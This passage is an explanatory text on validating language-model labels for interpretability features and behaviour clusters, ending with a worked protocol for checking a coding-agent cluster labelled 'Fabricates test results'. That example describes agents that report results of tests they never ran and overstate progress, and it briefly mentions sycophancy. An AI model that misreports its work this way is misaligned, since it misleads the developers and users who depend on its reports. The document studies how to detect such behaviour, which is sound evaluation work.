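These checks could catch an implausible label, but not a false one that seemed plausible. To protect users' privacy, neither the outside researchers nor Anthropic's staff compared the labels with the Claude conversations behind them. The WildChat trial was a better opportunity to make that comparison, since anyone can read the WildChat conversations.

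Anthropic also warns against using Clio's published accuracy to support labels for a model's behavior or a user's emotions, because the original tests covered only topics. Labels for behavior can be exaggerated, partly because Claude's prompt slightly favors clusters that clearly describe harm. For example, Claude might describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy".

The phrasing of a question can also lead a model to report a problem that isn't there. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the model answering will find something, however minor. Anthropic therefore recommends including an option such as "nothing notable".

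### Known answers for features

Researchers can test a feature's label using datasets that people have already annotated. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) looked for the feature that best separated the two classes in each of many datasets. One feature distinguished Italian concepts from others with an AUC of 0.989. AUC is the probability that a random Italian example scores higher than a random non-Italian one, so guessing would give 0.5. GPT-4o had labeled this feature "names of researchers and scientific authors", which would not have looked suspicious without the dataset.

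A match with a known category can also be a coincidence. Another feature identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.782, but it was active on strings of numbers. Perhaps such numbers were more common in headlines from those years. Renaming the feature "Obama-era headlines" would make its label misleading.

Paired examples can rule out many such coincidences. For *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that differed in one attribute. In one pair, an image generator changed a bird's breast from plain to spotted but kept the same bird, pose and background. In others, it removed an object, such as an umbrella, from a busy scene. The researchers checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

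They had already matched features to attributes using ordinary photographs that people had annotated. The pairs then tested whether those features changed in the right direction:

score = change for the added attribute − change for the removed attribute

Suppose the features matched to "spotted breast" are active in 10% of the original images and 70% of the edited ones, a change of 0.60. Activity for the features matched to "plain breast" falls from 75% to 20%, a change of −0.55. The score is the difference between the two changes, 0.60 − (−0.55) = 1.15. It would be zero if the edit had no effect on how often the features were active.

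Trained autoencoders scored well above zero, while untrained ones and random activity scored close to it. But a good match on ordinary photographs didn't guarantee a good score on the pairs. With one common design, larger autoencoders matched the bird annotations better up to about 2,000 features, but their scores on the pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. Some of their features had probably matched things that often accompany an attribute, such as the background, rather than the attribute itself.

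This benchmark tests attributes people chose in advance, so it can't show whether a freely written label is right. It is also only as good as its annotations. If an autoencoder had an excellent feature for something nobody annotated, the test would miss it.

### Changing the approach to see whether the cluster follows

In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) named clusters and also ran an intervention. They had eight models solve 3,800 math problems and clustered the solutions by the models' internal activity. They expected the clusters to reflect a solution's approach (such as checking every possible case) more than its topic (such as probability).

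Two language models acted as judges and tried to name the approach in each of 225 clusters, using the five solutions nearest its center. A name counted only if at least four of the five solutions followed that approach and it did more than repeat the topic. For comparison, the judges also saw 80 control groups, each with five random solutions from other clusters of the same problem collection:

| Judge | Real clusters with a coherent approach | Control groups with a coherent approach |
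|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 11% |

Using controls from the same collection was a good choice, because solutions to similar problems could easily seem to share an approach. But the comparison still favors the real clusters, because each was represented by its five most typical solutions, while the control solutions came from anywhere in several clusters. The results are strong evidence that a cluster's most typical members share an approach, but they don't show how well the names fit the other members.

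The researchers then took 50 problems and wrote two paraphrases of each, along with prompts that asked for different valid approaches. They clustered the new solutions and measured how often the solution to a paraphrase stayed in the original problem's cluster. They also measured how often the solutions to one problem's approach prompts fell into at least two clusters. They concluded that seven of the eight models met their criteria.

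These two measures aren't directly comparable, because several prompts have more chances to produce a difference than one paraphrase does. Suppose a problem has three approach prompts, and each is as likely to stay in the original cluster as a paraphrase is. If that probability is s and the prompts move independently, the chance that they don't all stay is 1 − s³. The last column below gives this figure for some of the models:

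| Model | Paraphrases that stayed | Problems whose approach prompts landed in different clusters | Expected if the approach made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 82% | 94% | At most 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 70% | 84% | At most 66% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78% | 60% | At most 53% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% | 64% | At most 63% |

The requested approach clearly mattered for Ministral, but the evidence for the smallest Qwen model is much weaker. The expected figures are rough, since problems had 2.6 approach prompts on average, and with two prompts the expected figure for the smallest Qwen model would fall to 48%. Measuring paraphrases and approach prompts in the same way would settle the question.

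The experiment also didn't test the names, because the new solutions formed new clusters. To test a name such as "trial division", researchers could ask a model to solve new problems by trial division and by other methods, then assign the solutions to the original clusters. If the name is accurate, only the trial-division solutions should end up in the cluster with that name.

### What steering can confirm

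Steering is one way to intervene on a feature. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) uses steering to test clusters of possible continuations of a text. The researchers choose one representative continuation from each cluster and find the features that contributed to it. They then raise or lower those features and measure whether the model shifts toward or away from that cluster's continuations. Before comparing scores, they subtract the average score across all possible tokens, so that raising every token's score equally doesn't count as success.

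Steering can confirm that raising a feature pushes the model's output in the direction its label describes. The evidence is stronger if the researchers write down the expected effect first, if lowering the feature has the opposite effect, and if features with unrelated labels don't have the same effect.

A steering test can't confirm that the label describes the text that activates the feature, or that the feature has the effect seen in the test at its normal level of activity. If the label describes only the activating text, a failed steering test doesn't refute it.

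### A protocol for one behavior cluster

Suppose an analyst clusters 20,000 runs of coding agents, and a language model labels one cluster of 400 runs "Fabricates test results". Before deciding whether to delay a release, a developer wants to know if the label can be trusted.

The analyst first sets aside 50 random members for the final test, then reruns the clustering with several different seeds. For each rerun, they find the new cluster that shares the most members with the original. If the original has 400 runs and the new cluster has 380, with 300 in both, the Jaccard similarity is 300 / (400 + 380 − 300), or about 0.63. There is no agreed minimum, but if the original 400 runs usually scatter across many clusters, the developer shouldn't treat the cluster as a natural group, and the analyst may do better to define the behavior directly.

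Next, three people independently read some of the cluster's other members and name the cluster before they see the machine's label. They also receive a few groups of random runs, and can answer that the runs in a group have nothing in common. Suppose they name the cluster "says tests passed without running them", "reports untested work as tested" and "overstates progress". None of them uses "fabricates", which implies an intention to deceive that the runs may not show. The analyst settles on "Reports results of tests it hasn't run".

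The analyst then turns this name into rules that someone else could apply:

- **Include** a run if the agent reports the result of a test that it hasn't run since it last changed the code.
- **Exclude** a run if the agent only predicts that a test will pass, or repeats a result that the user supplied.

*ValiTex* (Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner, 2023), a checklist for measuring concepts in text, recommends explaining how a concept should appear in the text before measuring it. It also suggests a small pilot to see whether people agree. A pilot for a cluster label might show that readers disagree about agents that run half of the tests and report that everything passes. The analyst should settle such cases before the final test.

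For that test, two readers apply the rules to the 50 members set aside, 50 runs from the most similar clusters, and 50 random runs from everywhere else. The runs are in random order, and the readers don't know which cluster each one came from. The similar clusters provide the hardest cases, for the same reason that McCann's discrimination score compares a feature with its neighbors. The readers work independently and then resolve their disagreements, but the analyst keeps the original answers to measure agreement. Suppose these are the results:

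| Source of the runs | Runs in this group | Runs read | Fit the rules | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 400 | 50 | 40 (80%) | 67% to 89% |
| Similar clusters | 1,200 | 50 | 12 (24%) | 14% to 37% |
| Everywhere else | 18,400 | 50 | 1 (2%) | 0.4% to 10% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula. If p is the share that fits, n is the number of runs read and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, then

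interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For the members, p is 0.8 and n is 50, so this becomes (0.838 ± 0.117) / 1.077, or about 67% to 89%. The label was correct for 40 of the 50 members, but it might be wrong for anywhere from about a ninth to a third of the cluster. Reading 200 members and finding 160 that fit would narrow the interval to about 74% to 85%. The interval accounts only for chance in which members were sampled, so reading more wouldn't help if both readers misunderstood the rules in the same way.

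As with the cluster labeled "denies its error", the size of this cluster is a poor guide to how common the behavior is. Multiplying each group's size by its rate gives about 320 cases inside the cluster and 656 outside it, and more than half of the outside estimate depends on a single run. If the release depends on how common the behavior is, someone has to apply the rules to a much larger sample from outside the cluster.

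The analyst can publish the errors as part of the label:

> The label "Reports results of tests it hasn't run" fits 40 of 50 cluster members (95% interval: 67% to 89%), 12 of 50 runs from similar clusters and 1 of 50 other runs.

A note should describe the most common mistake, such as runs in which the agent ran the test but misread the output. It should also give the rules, the agreement between readers, the results of the reruns, and the models and dates covered. If a language model did the reading, the note should also give the model's exact version. Birkenmaier and colleagues avoid closed commercial models for measurement because a company can change them without anyone noticing.

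The analyst can reasonably rewrite the rules after seeing the ten members that didn't fit. But the new rules need to be tested on a new sample, because the analyst has seen the answers to the old one.
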